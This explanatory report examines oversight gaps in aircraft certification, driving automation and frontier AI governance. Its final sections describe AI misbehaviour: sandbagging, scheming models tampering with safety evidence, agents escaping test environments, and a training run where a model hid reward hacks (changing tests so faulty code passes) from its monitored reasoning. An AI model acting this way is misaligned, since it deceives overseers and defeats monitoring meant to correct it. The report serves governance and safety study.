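Boeing's reasoning about the original MCAS was easier to defend. A false angle-of-attack reading in ordinary flight would not have activated it, because it also needed a high G-force. Its limit of 0.6 degrees kept any single mistake small. The low-speed version had to work without a high G-force, so it lost the first protection.

The new limit also made a slow response by the pilot matter more. Boeing assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would respond within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in that time, which Boeing thought pilots could manage. At that rate, MCAS would reach the old limit in just over two seconds, so a pilot who took ten seconds to respond would face no more movement than one who took four. With the new limit, the stabilizer could keep moving for about nine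 seconds, so the slower pilot would face more than twice as much movement as the faster one.

A simulator session in 2012, before the redesign, had already cast doubt on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. One Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted stabilizer movement and found the result "catastrophic". The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the FAA's guidance on reaction times, which was written for test pilots who know which fault is coming.

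Boeing also assumed that the aircraft would rarely be in the relevant range of speeds and manoeuvres. It put the chance at one in a thousand, which helped it show that a failure it rated "hazardous" had a probability of no more than one in ten million, as required. The reviewers thought this misused a figure intended for choosing test flights. In any case, an assumption about rarity needs rechecking when a function starts to work in more conditions.

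Boeing did not update the safety assessment because it had already analysed high speed, which it considered the critical case. It treated repeated activations as no worse than one because it assumed the pilots would fully correct each one before the next. For sensor faults, engineers had examined the worst combination, in which one sensor failed and the other gave a false reading. They had rated this combination catastrophic, so they did not revisit the analysis when Boeing added MCAS. But MCAS had made a false reading from a single sensor dangerous too, and that was much more likely than the combination.

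### The missing review of the aircraft and its crew

The MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that modifies an existing model must show that the changes, and the areas they affect, meet the applicable standards. The angle-of-attack sensors affected MCAS, but they fell outside the review because Boeing had not changed them and MCAS did not affect them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that reviewers also examine "areas affecting a change".

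According to the reviewers, the rule was intended to make each review start from the whole aircraft and exclude only what a change clearly did not affect. Boeing instead submitted each change separately, with evidence that it met a particular regulation. Many of the documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among them. Boeing did not have to give the FAA its aircraft-level safety assessment.

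Much of this work did not take the crew into account. Nobody selected MCAS for extra scrutiny of how pilots would interact with it, so nobody designed tests for that. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which the House committee quotes, found that Boeing had simulated an unwanted MCAS activation without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would trigger. The Lion Air crew had to deal with MCAS, a vibrating control column, and false speed and altitude readings at the same time.

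During discussions of pilot training, the FAA raised the concern that the many differences between the MAX and its predecessor might together require more training than each would separately. Boeing replied that FAA guidance did not require it to consider cumulative effects. The FAA accepted this answer on January 26, 2016, two months before Boeing strengthened MCAS.

### Commercial pressure and withheld information

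The House investigators emphasized Boeing's conduct more. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a culture of concealment among the five main factors in their report.

There is good evidence of a commercial motive. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013, a group of employees worried that calling MCAS a new function could lead to "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. A Boeing employee who acted for the FAA approved the plan. The company's record of the discussion mentioned the cost of changing manuals and training.

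Between 2015 and 2018, Boeing wrote six versions of an internal document that mentioned the danger of a pilot taking ten seconds to react. The FAA apparently never received any of them, and Boeing could find no record of having sent them. In its defence, Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS by name, called it new, and informed the FAA that it would work at low speeds. Boeing also said that FAA staff had seen the expanded version in flight tests.

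If Boeing's account is right, the information reached some people at the FAA but not the official who was asked about the manual. The Joint Authorities Technical Review likewise found that the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS" but that information about it went to "disconnected groups". Concealment from the regulator also cannot explain why Boeing's chief project engineer approved the design without knowing about the single sensor.

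It also cannot explain the confusion among Boeing's engineers. In December 2015, an engineer who also acted for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In June 2016, another asked what would happen if the reading was faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do in either crash. A week after that exchange, participants in a meeting considered false readings and decided that no redesign was needed.

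Commercial pressure helps explain why doubts were so often settled in favour of less scrutiny and less training. Dividing the work also made an incomplete account hard to detect. The board that assessed pilot training had received so little information about MCAS that the reviewers thought it would not have known anything was missing. If Boeing had been more open, the FAA would probably have reviewed the change more closely, but the FAA's certification staff could also have told their colleagues in the Aircraft Evaluation Group about it.

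### Which gaps the case involved

The clearest gap was in information. The Aircraft Evaluation Group had to evaluate the assumptions about how crews would respond, but it did not know how powerful MCAS had become. This stemmed from a coordination gap between that group and the certification staff. Pilots who worked on certification did not necessarily know how airlines operate, and those who evaluated operations did not necessarily know the details of certification.

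The case for an ownership gap is stronger here than at General Motors, though it is narrow. A special committee of the Department of Transportation found that nobody had been required to assess the total risk of operating the system. Boeing had a general duty to deliver a safe aircraft but, as with Pratt & Whitney's integration teams, the general duty did not ensure that anyone did the specific job, which here was reassessing the aircraft and its crew after a late change.

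The authority gap is less certain. The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft. The Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf also had formal authority, but they had to try to resolve problems inside Boeing before involving FAA experts, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on them.

Dividing oversight by lifecycle stage works best when each stage is finished before the next begins. Boeing was still changing the MAX's design during certification and while the FAA was deciding what to tell pilots, so each group could base its decision on a version that another group had already replaced.

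### What changed afterwards

The grounded aircraft returned to service after Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors. The FAA's account of that process (2022) lists the use of a single sensor, MCAS's repeated commands and the extent of its control over the stabilizer as separate safety issues. The agency also appointed a board of independent experts in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing to evaluate the redesign (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022).

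Even this review was not fully independent. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The assumption about pilots' reaction time was one of those that had proved wrong in the crashes.

Congress passed a reform law, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, and in February 2021 the chair of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure pressed the FAA to implement it "without delay". An audit published that month by the Department of Transportation OIG, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. This suggests that better compliance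 with the existing rules would not have been enough.

The Inspector General made 14 recommendations, and the FAA agreed with all of them. Two were still listed as open in June 2026, five years later. One is for the FAA to update the Changed Product Rule, which had left the sensors out of the review, to deal with new technology in existing aircraft. The other is for formal procedures, including written records of approvals, for the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which had not heard about the redesign.

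The other 12 recommendations are closed, which shows that the FAA acted on them but not that its staff now catch such changes. According to AVweb, a 2023 review by the Inspector General found that the FAA still lacked quantifiable data on human factors. The safety record since the MAX returned also can't show whether FAA staff now catch such changes, because a flawed certification process can go a long time without causing a fatal crash. In the five years before the 2019 review, airliners worldwide averaged one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights.

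### When an approved agent gets new powers

AI agents are easier to change after approval than aircraft, often by editing a setting, which takes seconds. Suppose a company divides oversight of its agents by lifecycle stage. A release committee tests each agent, an operations team runs it, and a training team teaches employees to supervise it.

The release committee approves an agent that pays suppliers' invoices. The agent can pay up to $500 at a time, and only after an employee has confirmed the delivery. It takes bank details from a single database. An employee looks over the payments every evening. The committee knows that the database sometimes contains errors, but concludes that a mistake would be small and that someone would soon notice it.

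Over the next few months, the operations team raises the limit to $5,000 and drops the delivery check for regular suppliers. It also lets the agent remember bank details instead of looking them up every time. If the database contains a wrong account number, the agent can now send several large payments to a stranger before the evening check, and it may keep using that number after someone corrects the database. None of these updates changed the database, so a review limited to the new features and what they affect would leave it out. The training team still tells employees that the agent makes small payments.

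The release committee could prevent this by recording the assumptions behind its approval: the payment limit, the delivery check, the source of the bank details and the time an employee would need to notice a mistake. A change to any of them would suspend the approval for the affected payments until the committee had reviewed the change and told the training team. Other changes could go ahead, because retesting an agent after every edit would take too long. The list would still omit assumptions nobody had noticed, and a supplier's unannounced update to the underlying model might not trigger a review.

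The operations team should not decide alone whether a change matters. Boeing both changed MCAS and judged that its safety assessment did not need updating. The committee should also compare the agent with the version it originally approved, because ten increases of $450 would each look minor but would together raise the limit from $500 to $5,000.

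## Driving automation: rules that depend on the level of autonomy

The payment agent in the last example became more autonomous when the operations team dropped the delivery check for regular suppliers. A company that divides oversight by autonomy level has to notice such changes, because the level determines which body is responsible for the agent. Car regulators already use this kind of division, and their experience shows that a system's level can matter a great deal.

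### Six levels and one important line

SAE International, an engineering standards organization, sorts driving systems into six levels. SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) gives an example of each:

| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or intervenes briefly | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives with some help | Lane centring or adaptive cruise control |
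| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Supervises constantly | Lane centring and adaptive cruise control |
| 3 | Drives in some conditions | Takes over when the system asks | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4 | Drives in some conditions and needs nobody to take over | Rides as a passenger | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Drives everywhere, in all conditions | Rides as a passenger | The same taxi with no limits on where it can go |

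The important change between levels 2 and 3 is who is driving. Up to level 2, the person is driving, even with their feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, but from level 3 they are not driving while the system is on, even if they are in the driver's seat.

The levels describe how a person and a system share the work of driving, not how well the system drives, so a bad level 4 system can be more dangerous than a good level 2 one. A system that handles almost every street by itself is still level 2 if its maker designed it to need a person watching. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) presents the levels as descriptions, not requirements, but the levels have legal force because lawmakers and regulators wrote them into their rules.

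### What changes at level 3

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. Its *Order to Adopt* limits the term "autonomous vehicle" to levels 3, 4 and 5, and requires a permit to operate such a vehicle in autonomous mode on a public road. The manufacturer must also describe its safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

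According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), manufacturers must test first with a driver and then without one before offering a commercial service. A car needs at least 100,000 test miles before driverless commercial use. A manufacturer that changes the automation level needs a modified permit and must meet further mileage requirements. The DMV can also restrict a manufacturer's fleet size, locations and speeds, as it explained in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. None of these rules apply to level 2 cars. The Teamsters union has sued to have the rules repealed, as Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*.

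The federal regulator, NHTSA, draws the same line but attaches less to it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report certain crashes if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended:

| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
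| Vehicle towed away, but none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Only property damage | No report | Monthly report if the damage exceeds $1,000, or if the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved |
| Reports NHTSA expects each year | 3,704 | 5,425 |

In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA explains that it requires more reporting at the higher levels because those systems do all the driving themselves. One commenter asked the agency to drop level 2 from the order, but NHTSA refused because level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations. It expects 6,514 five-day reports a year, 57% of them about level 2, so an exemption would have eliminated more than half of its reports on the most serious crashes. These counts do not show which level is safer, because far more level 2 cars are on the road and the order does not require the mileage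 data needed to calculate crash rates.

A wrong label matters more in California, where it can remove a vehicle from the permit system. Under the federal order, companies would still have to report a mislabelled system's worst crashes. NHTSA found that companies had mistakenly reported level 2 systems as automated driving systems, the term for level 3 and above, and vice versa.

### Tesla on both sides of the line

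Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can follow a route, steer, change lanes and park, but the driver must supervise it. Tesla told the California DMV that the system could not perform the whole driving task and was therefore at level 2. The DMV agreed that its autonomous-vehicle rules did not apply. At the time, those rules, set out in the California Code of Regulations, expressly excluded driver assistance that needed human monitoring. In 2022, DMV director Steve Gordon wrote to a state senator that the agency was "revisiting" its decision.

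Tesla's advertising gave a different impression. In 2019, the consumer groups Center for Auto Safety (2019) and Consumer Watchdog complained to the DMV that no other carmaker described level 2 vehicles as "self-driving". The DMV began proceedings against Tesla's licences in 2023. In December 2025, it ruled that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, according to *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). A judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the dealer suspension by changing how it used "Autopilot". Insurance Journal reported that Tesla avoided a halt to its sales.

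The advertising ruling depended on the finding that Tesla's cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles. The same finding keeps them outside the permit system. The two results are consistent, since a car that needs supervision is at level 2 and calling it self-driving is misleading. But neither the permit rules nor the advertising case involved testing whether drivers keep paying attention to a system that seldom needs them.

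The 2026 rules give the DMV more latitude to question how a manufacturer classifies its vehicles. They cover vehicles "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at level 3 or above, and the DMV may use any relevant information to decide whether a vehicle qualifies. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) mentions demonstrations, reports from other agencies and media coverage as examples. Tesla could still argue that it designed its current system to need supervision, even if it hopes to sell a more autonomous one later.

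NHTSA can investigate a defect at any level. In October 2025, it opened an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, according to a Xinhua report reposted by Sina Auto (2026). The agency was examining 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws, for example by running red lights. Fourteen of the reports involved crashes, which injured 23 people. In June 2026, NHTSA opened another investigation after a Model 3 hit a house and killed a resident. The driver told deputies that he had been using driver assistance, TechSpot reported.

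NHTSA is therefore responsible for overseeing defects in level 2 systems, so Tesla's case is not an ownership gap in that respect. Oversight of level 2 and level 3 systems differs mostly in timing. California examines a level 3 system before the public can use it, whereas NHTSA investigated Tesla after crashes and complaints.

By late 2026, Tesla also had a vehicle that could not be level 2, the Cybercab. It has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger cannot take over. The Cybercab was carrying passengers in some US cities, and in November Tesla began selling it to selected customers (Digital Journal, *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'*, 2026). Federal officials had opened an investigation of it in September (NOTUS, *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis*, 2026). In October, NHTSA was reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's fleet of about 1,000 Robotaxis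 was speeding in school zones (Lambert, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, 2026).

Tesla's ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area still put a person in every driver's seat. It used an ordinary charter permit, the kind a limousine company holds, and had no autonomous-vehicle permit. This comes from a weak source, an AI-generated Sina Finance article titled *Tesla Is Not on California's Self-Driving Permit List* (2026). If the article is right, removing those drivers would put the service under a different system of oversight, even if the software stayed the same.

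Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving to Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading, but kept the name Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the United States, according to Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026).

### The death in Tempe

A person in the driver's seat is a safeguard only if that person is watching the road. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported its investigation of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

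The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never predicted her path correctly. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres to avoid reacting to false alarms. It had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Uber relied on the operator to intervene, but the operator was looking at a phone.

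| Who | Responsibility | What the safety board found |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Watch the road and take over if necessary | Distracted by a phone throughout the trip |
| Uber's test programme | Assess the risks, and train and supervise operators | Inadequate risk assessment, and few checks on whether operators were paying attention |
| Arizona | Oversee testing on the state's roads | Did not require developers to apply or submit a safety plan for review |
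| NHTSA | Oversee vehicle safety nationally | Invited developers to submit safety self-assessments, but did not require or evaluate them |

The safety board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired. Uber had cut the number of operators in each vehicle from two to one a few months before the crash. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

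Someone at Uber was responsible for the risk that an operator would stop watching, but no public body had to check the company's plan for managing that risk. This comes close to an ownership gap among the regulators. Defining the levels of autonomy better would not have closed the gap, because Arizona did not review test plans at any level.

The definition had mattered earlier in California, where Uber began testing in San Francisco in December 2016 and argued that its cars needed no permit because a person had to monitor them. The DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona. That argument would fail under the current rules. California counts a test vehicle as autonomous whether or not somebody is monitoring it, and NHTSA's order classifies a prototype by what its developer intends the finished system to do. Neither rule covers a finished product that its maker designed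 to need supervision.

### Two scales for AI agents

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the role that remains for the user:

| Level | User's role | How the user and the agent share the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work and asks the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out the work, and the user can take over at any time |
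| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or before certain important actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can watch it or stop it |

On this scale, an agent's autonomy is a design choice separate from its capability. A very capable agent can work at level 1 if its designers make it wait for instructions.

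The levels do not create any duties by themselves. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" setting the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would first have to submit evidence that the agent behaves acceptably at that level. Each certificate would apply to a particular combination of model, tools and operating environment, so a developer that gave the agent a new tool might need a new certificate.

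Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework describes four degrees of human involvement. A person approves every step at the most cautious level, significant steps at the second, and only critical steps at the third. The agent needs no approval at the fourth, and people may review its actions afterwards.

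The framework asks organizations to consider other factors besides autonomy, such as the agent's access to sensitive data and whether anyone can reverse its actions. It also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, which contributed to the crash in Tempe.

### How an agent can end up in the wrong tier

Suppose that at the imaginary company, a small assistant team quickly reviews agents that need an employee's approval to act, while an autonomy committee takes a month to review agents that act alone.

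A developer in a hurry can add an approval button and send the agent to the assistant team. If the agent makes 240 requests an hour, the employee reviewing them has 15 seconds for each and will probably approve nearly all of them. The agent then acts almost alone, even though it formally needs approval. The assistant team could detect this by mixing some obviously wrong requests in with the real ones and counting how many the employee rejects. Like the California DMV, the team would then be relying on evidence other than the developer's description.

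An agent's autonomy can also change in the middle of a task, for example when an employee who is tired of approving requests clicks "always allow". Cars can switch modes during a trip too. NHTSA's order covers the 30 seconds before a crash partly to allow for the time it takes to hand over control and for drivers who are confused about which mode the car is in. The company could record the approval setting with every action. It should also assign each agent to a tier based on the most autonomous setting employees can select, because a committee can't review every change of setting.

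Several agents that each have little autonomy can together form a highly autonomous system. Suppose one agent drafts refunds but cannot pay them, a second checks the drafts, and a third pays whatever the second approves. The assistant team might pass the first two because neither can move money, and the third because it acts only on approval. Yet no person sees a refund before the third agent pays it. SAE's levels offer little help because they describe how one vehicle's system shares the driving with a person. The company would have to classify the whole chain of agents, and failures that arise among several agents may need separate checks.

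### The case for tiers

If the autonomy committee spent a month on every agent that suggests changes to a document, it would have less time for the one that pays refunds. NHTSA similarly stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes to concentrate on severe ones. It estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on the current reports, down from 31,319 under the previous requirements. Autonomy is also a reasonable guide to danger, because the less often a person checks an agent's work, the longer a mistake can go unnoticed.

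Regulators can also correct tiers that work poorly. California has rewritten its definition of an autonomous vehicle and requires a new review when a manufacturer changes a vehicle's level of autonomy. NHTSA has revised its order three times since 2021 and plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

These are good reasons to give autonomous systems more attention, but not to ignore the others. The federal order is the better model for a company in this respect because it keeps a minimum duty at level 2. The imaginary company could require a report of every serious incident, whatever the agent's tier. It could also send any agent that can move money or delete data to the autonomy committee, even if an employee must approve each action. An agent that only drafts text could stay with the assistant team until somebody connects it to another agent or gives it a new tool.

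## How frontier AI companies divide oversight by risk type and stage of development

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, rely less on autonomy tiers than car regulators do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that lists the severe risks they watch for and sets capability levels at which they take extra precautions. The precautions also depend on whether a model is in training, used internally or available to the public.

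The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and the companies change them often. Anthropic put five versions into effect between February and July 2026.

### Which risks the companies track

Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and keeps risks it understands less well in separate research categories, according to The Decoder. One such category is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, it still used the existing thresholds to rate its model Astra, which became the first to reach the top level for cybersecurity (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*).

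The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April.

| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds | Tracked, along with nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No separate threshold | Tracked |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Tracked |
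| Misaligned AI, which acts against its developer's intentions | Research categories | Threshold | Tracked |
| Large-scale manipulation of people | Not tracked | No separate threshold | Tracked, with an "exploratory" threshold |

OpenAI used to test for manipulation before releasing a model. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company decided to rely instead on its usage rules and on monitoring after release.

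Companies can also measure the same risk differently. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. Google's highest threshold is met if a model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. A model that could replace everyone at three times the cost would cross Anthropic's threshold but not Google's.

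### Who assesses, decides and overrules

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report | Internal experts, with outside experts as needed |
| Who decides | Company leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | "The appropriate governance function" |
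| Who can overrule them | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in one type of case | Not named |
| What triggers a review | A planned release of a frontier model, a large advance in an agent (even one for internal use), or a significant change in how people can use a model | Every three to six months, plus a public release or internal deployment that brings significantly more capability or risk | The first external release of a new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities |

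OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can reject its recommendations. The group covers every risk category OpenAI tracks, so it could assess a model whose biological and hacking skills are dangerous in combination without involving another committee. This makes coordination gaps between risk types less likely, provided the group receives the relevant facts.

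Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer implements the policy, approves relevant development and deployment decisions, receives reports of violations and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". The board and the Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, normally see a Risk Report only after the officer and the chief executive have approved it. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create. A second approval is sensible here because a company under competitive pressure has an incentive to make that argument.

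Google's section on governance is one paragraph long. It says that Google has clearly assigned responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", but it does not name any committee or office that holds them. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin. Google may well have detailed internal mandates, but outsiders can't check them for ownership gaps.

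### Risks outside the categories or across two of them

The PocketOS deletion would fall outside all three frameworks because no attacker was directing the agent, it was not doing AI research, and the loss was far below the catastrophic scale the frameworks address. The frameworks are deliberately limited in scope. Anthropic explains that its Usage Policy and societal impacts research deal with other concerns, and Google has broader responsibility and safety practices.

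A usage policy, however, restricts what customers do with a model, so it is poorly suited to destructive mistakes that a model makes during a legitimate task. Product and engineering teams at these companies surely work on such mistakes, but none of the three frameworks names a person or committee responsible for severe but non-catastrophic failures by agents. It is possible that no one has been assigned this responsibility, but confirming that or ruling it out would require seeing the companies' internal mandates.

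Coverage is better for unexpected kinds of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's officer can interpret the policy to include them. OpenAI's advisory group can assign a risk to a research category before anyone knows how to measure it, and Google commits to looking for new risk domains.

Risks that fall into two categories are harder to manage when the categories have different rules. Google classifies cyberattacks as misuse, in which a person uses the model to cause harm. Its framework requires deployment safeguards against misuse for external releases but not for internal use, because Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough protection against malicious employees. Google has separate rules for the risk that a model acts against its developer's wishes. Under those rules, safeguards extend to "high-risk internal deployments", but only after the model reaches one of the capability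 levels for AI research or misalignment.

If a model reached the cyber threshold but none of those other levels, the framework would require Google to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, but not to add safeguards to its internal use. Background checks on employees cannot stop a model that breaks out of its test environment by itself, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

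This combination may be rare, because a model that is very good at hacking would probably meet the lowest misalignment level, which is defined by whether a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight. Google also notes that it may apply stricter safeguards than the framework requires for other reasons. Still, whether the framework requires safeguards depends on how Google's assessors classify the model's abilities, much as the handling of GM's ignition switch depended on whether stalling counted as a safety problem.

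Anthropic avoids this boundary by defining its misalignment threshold partly by how AI systems are used. The threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act with some autonomy and stealth. It covers such systems whether they would do damage by hacking or by quietly altering research results. The drawback is that a model can cross the threshold when a team gives it more access, without any retraining that would prompt someone to reassess it.

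Full risk reports are the best protection against problems that fall between risk categories. Anthropic's Risk Reports must assess each threat separately and then the overall risk, including how capabilities and safeguards fit together. They must also describe safeguards that have changed since the previous report. At least 200 employees receive the complete text, so a specialist in one area can notice a mistaken assumption about another. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also assesses loss of control as a whole, as well as separately assessing weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research.

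### Why internal deployment can escape review

A review before public release protects customers, but employees may have used the model for weeks or months by then. They may also have given it access no customer would get, such as to the company's source code or the systems that train its next model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the evaluator Apollo Research, warns that a company could unknowingly use a "scheming" model, one that secretly pursues its own goals, to automate AI research or even replace safety researchers. The model could then influence its successors before anyone outside the company knew it existed.

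According to Anthropic's policy, sabotage by a misaligned model is most plausible in the near term when AI companies use the model internally, because it could tamper with the evidence that people use to judge its safety. Anthropic's Risk Reports therefore cover internal models that could pose significantly greater misalignment or research risks than earlier ones, including any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that it poses those risks.

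The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, which can be after employees begin using the model. If employees began using a model on October 1 and Anthropic made its determination on October 29, the analysis would be due on November 28, after 58 days of use. GM's deadline for reporting safety defects had the same weakness, because employees could delay the determination that started it. Anthropic's officer is also supposed to approve relevant deployments in advance, but outsiders can see only the 30-day check.

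OpenAI's framework covers significant agents that only employees use, if those agents represent a substantial increase in capability. A "High" rating requires safeguards before deployment, and a "Critical" rating also requires them during development. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI also began to describe its safeguards by stage. They are sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against large-scale misuse after release.

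Some of these safeguards are specific enough to test. Models train without an internet connection, and training stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. For research jobs, OpenAI has a mechanism to stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). Monitoring requires about 20% more computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

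Google requires its main capability assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. It also runs lighter checks on versions of the model produced by post-training, the later phase in which developers shape a model's behaviour. Making a new model available to most people at Google does not by itself trigger the main assessment.

### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. In it, they must explain how they review risks before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company. They must also cover the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight.

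Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule. The state can learn about a dangerous internal model before the public does, but developers do not need its approval for the model, and it relies on their own assessments.

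All three companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before they put one of the most powerful models on the EU market, and carry out lighter evaluations at set points during development. Because the main trigger is still putting a model on the market, the code is weaker than SB 53 on models that a company does not release.

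The code does more than SB 53 to prevent ownership gaps. Signatories must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI and Anthropic must therefore assess manipulation for the EU, though neither company's main framework sets a threshold for it. Signatories must also assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, supporting that work and checking it. Google's one-paragraph governance section closely resembles this requirement, but the code does not require Google to tell the public who holds each responsibility.

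Both OpenAI and Anthropic keep legal compliance in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to cover California's law and the EU code. According to that document, the company's *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. This lets OpenAI go beyond the law, but staff must check a borderline model against two definitions. If different teams maintain the two documents, they must coordinate.

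### A training penalty that hid cheating

Decisions at one stage of development can undermine safeguards at a later one. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of bad behaviour. One such behaviour is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, for example by changing a test so that faulty code passes.

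*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty meant to discourage cheating also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could therefore avoid some of the punishment by not mentioning cheating there.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention its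 hacks less often.

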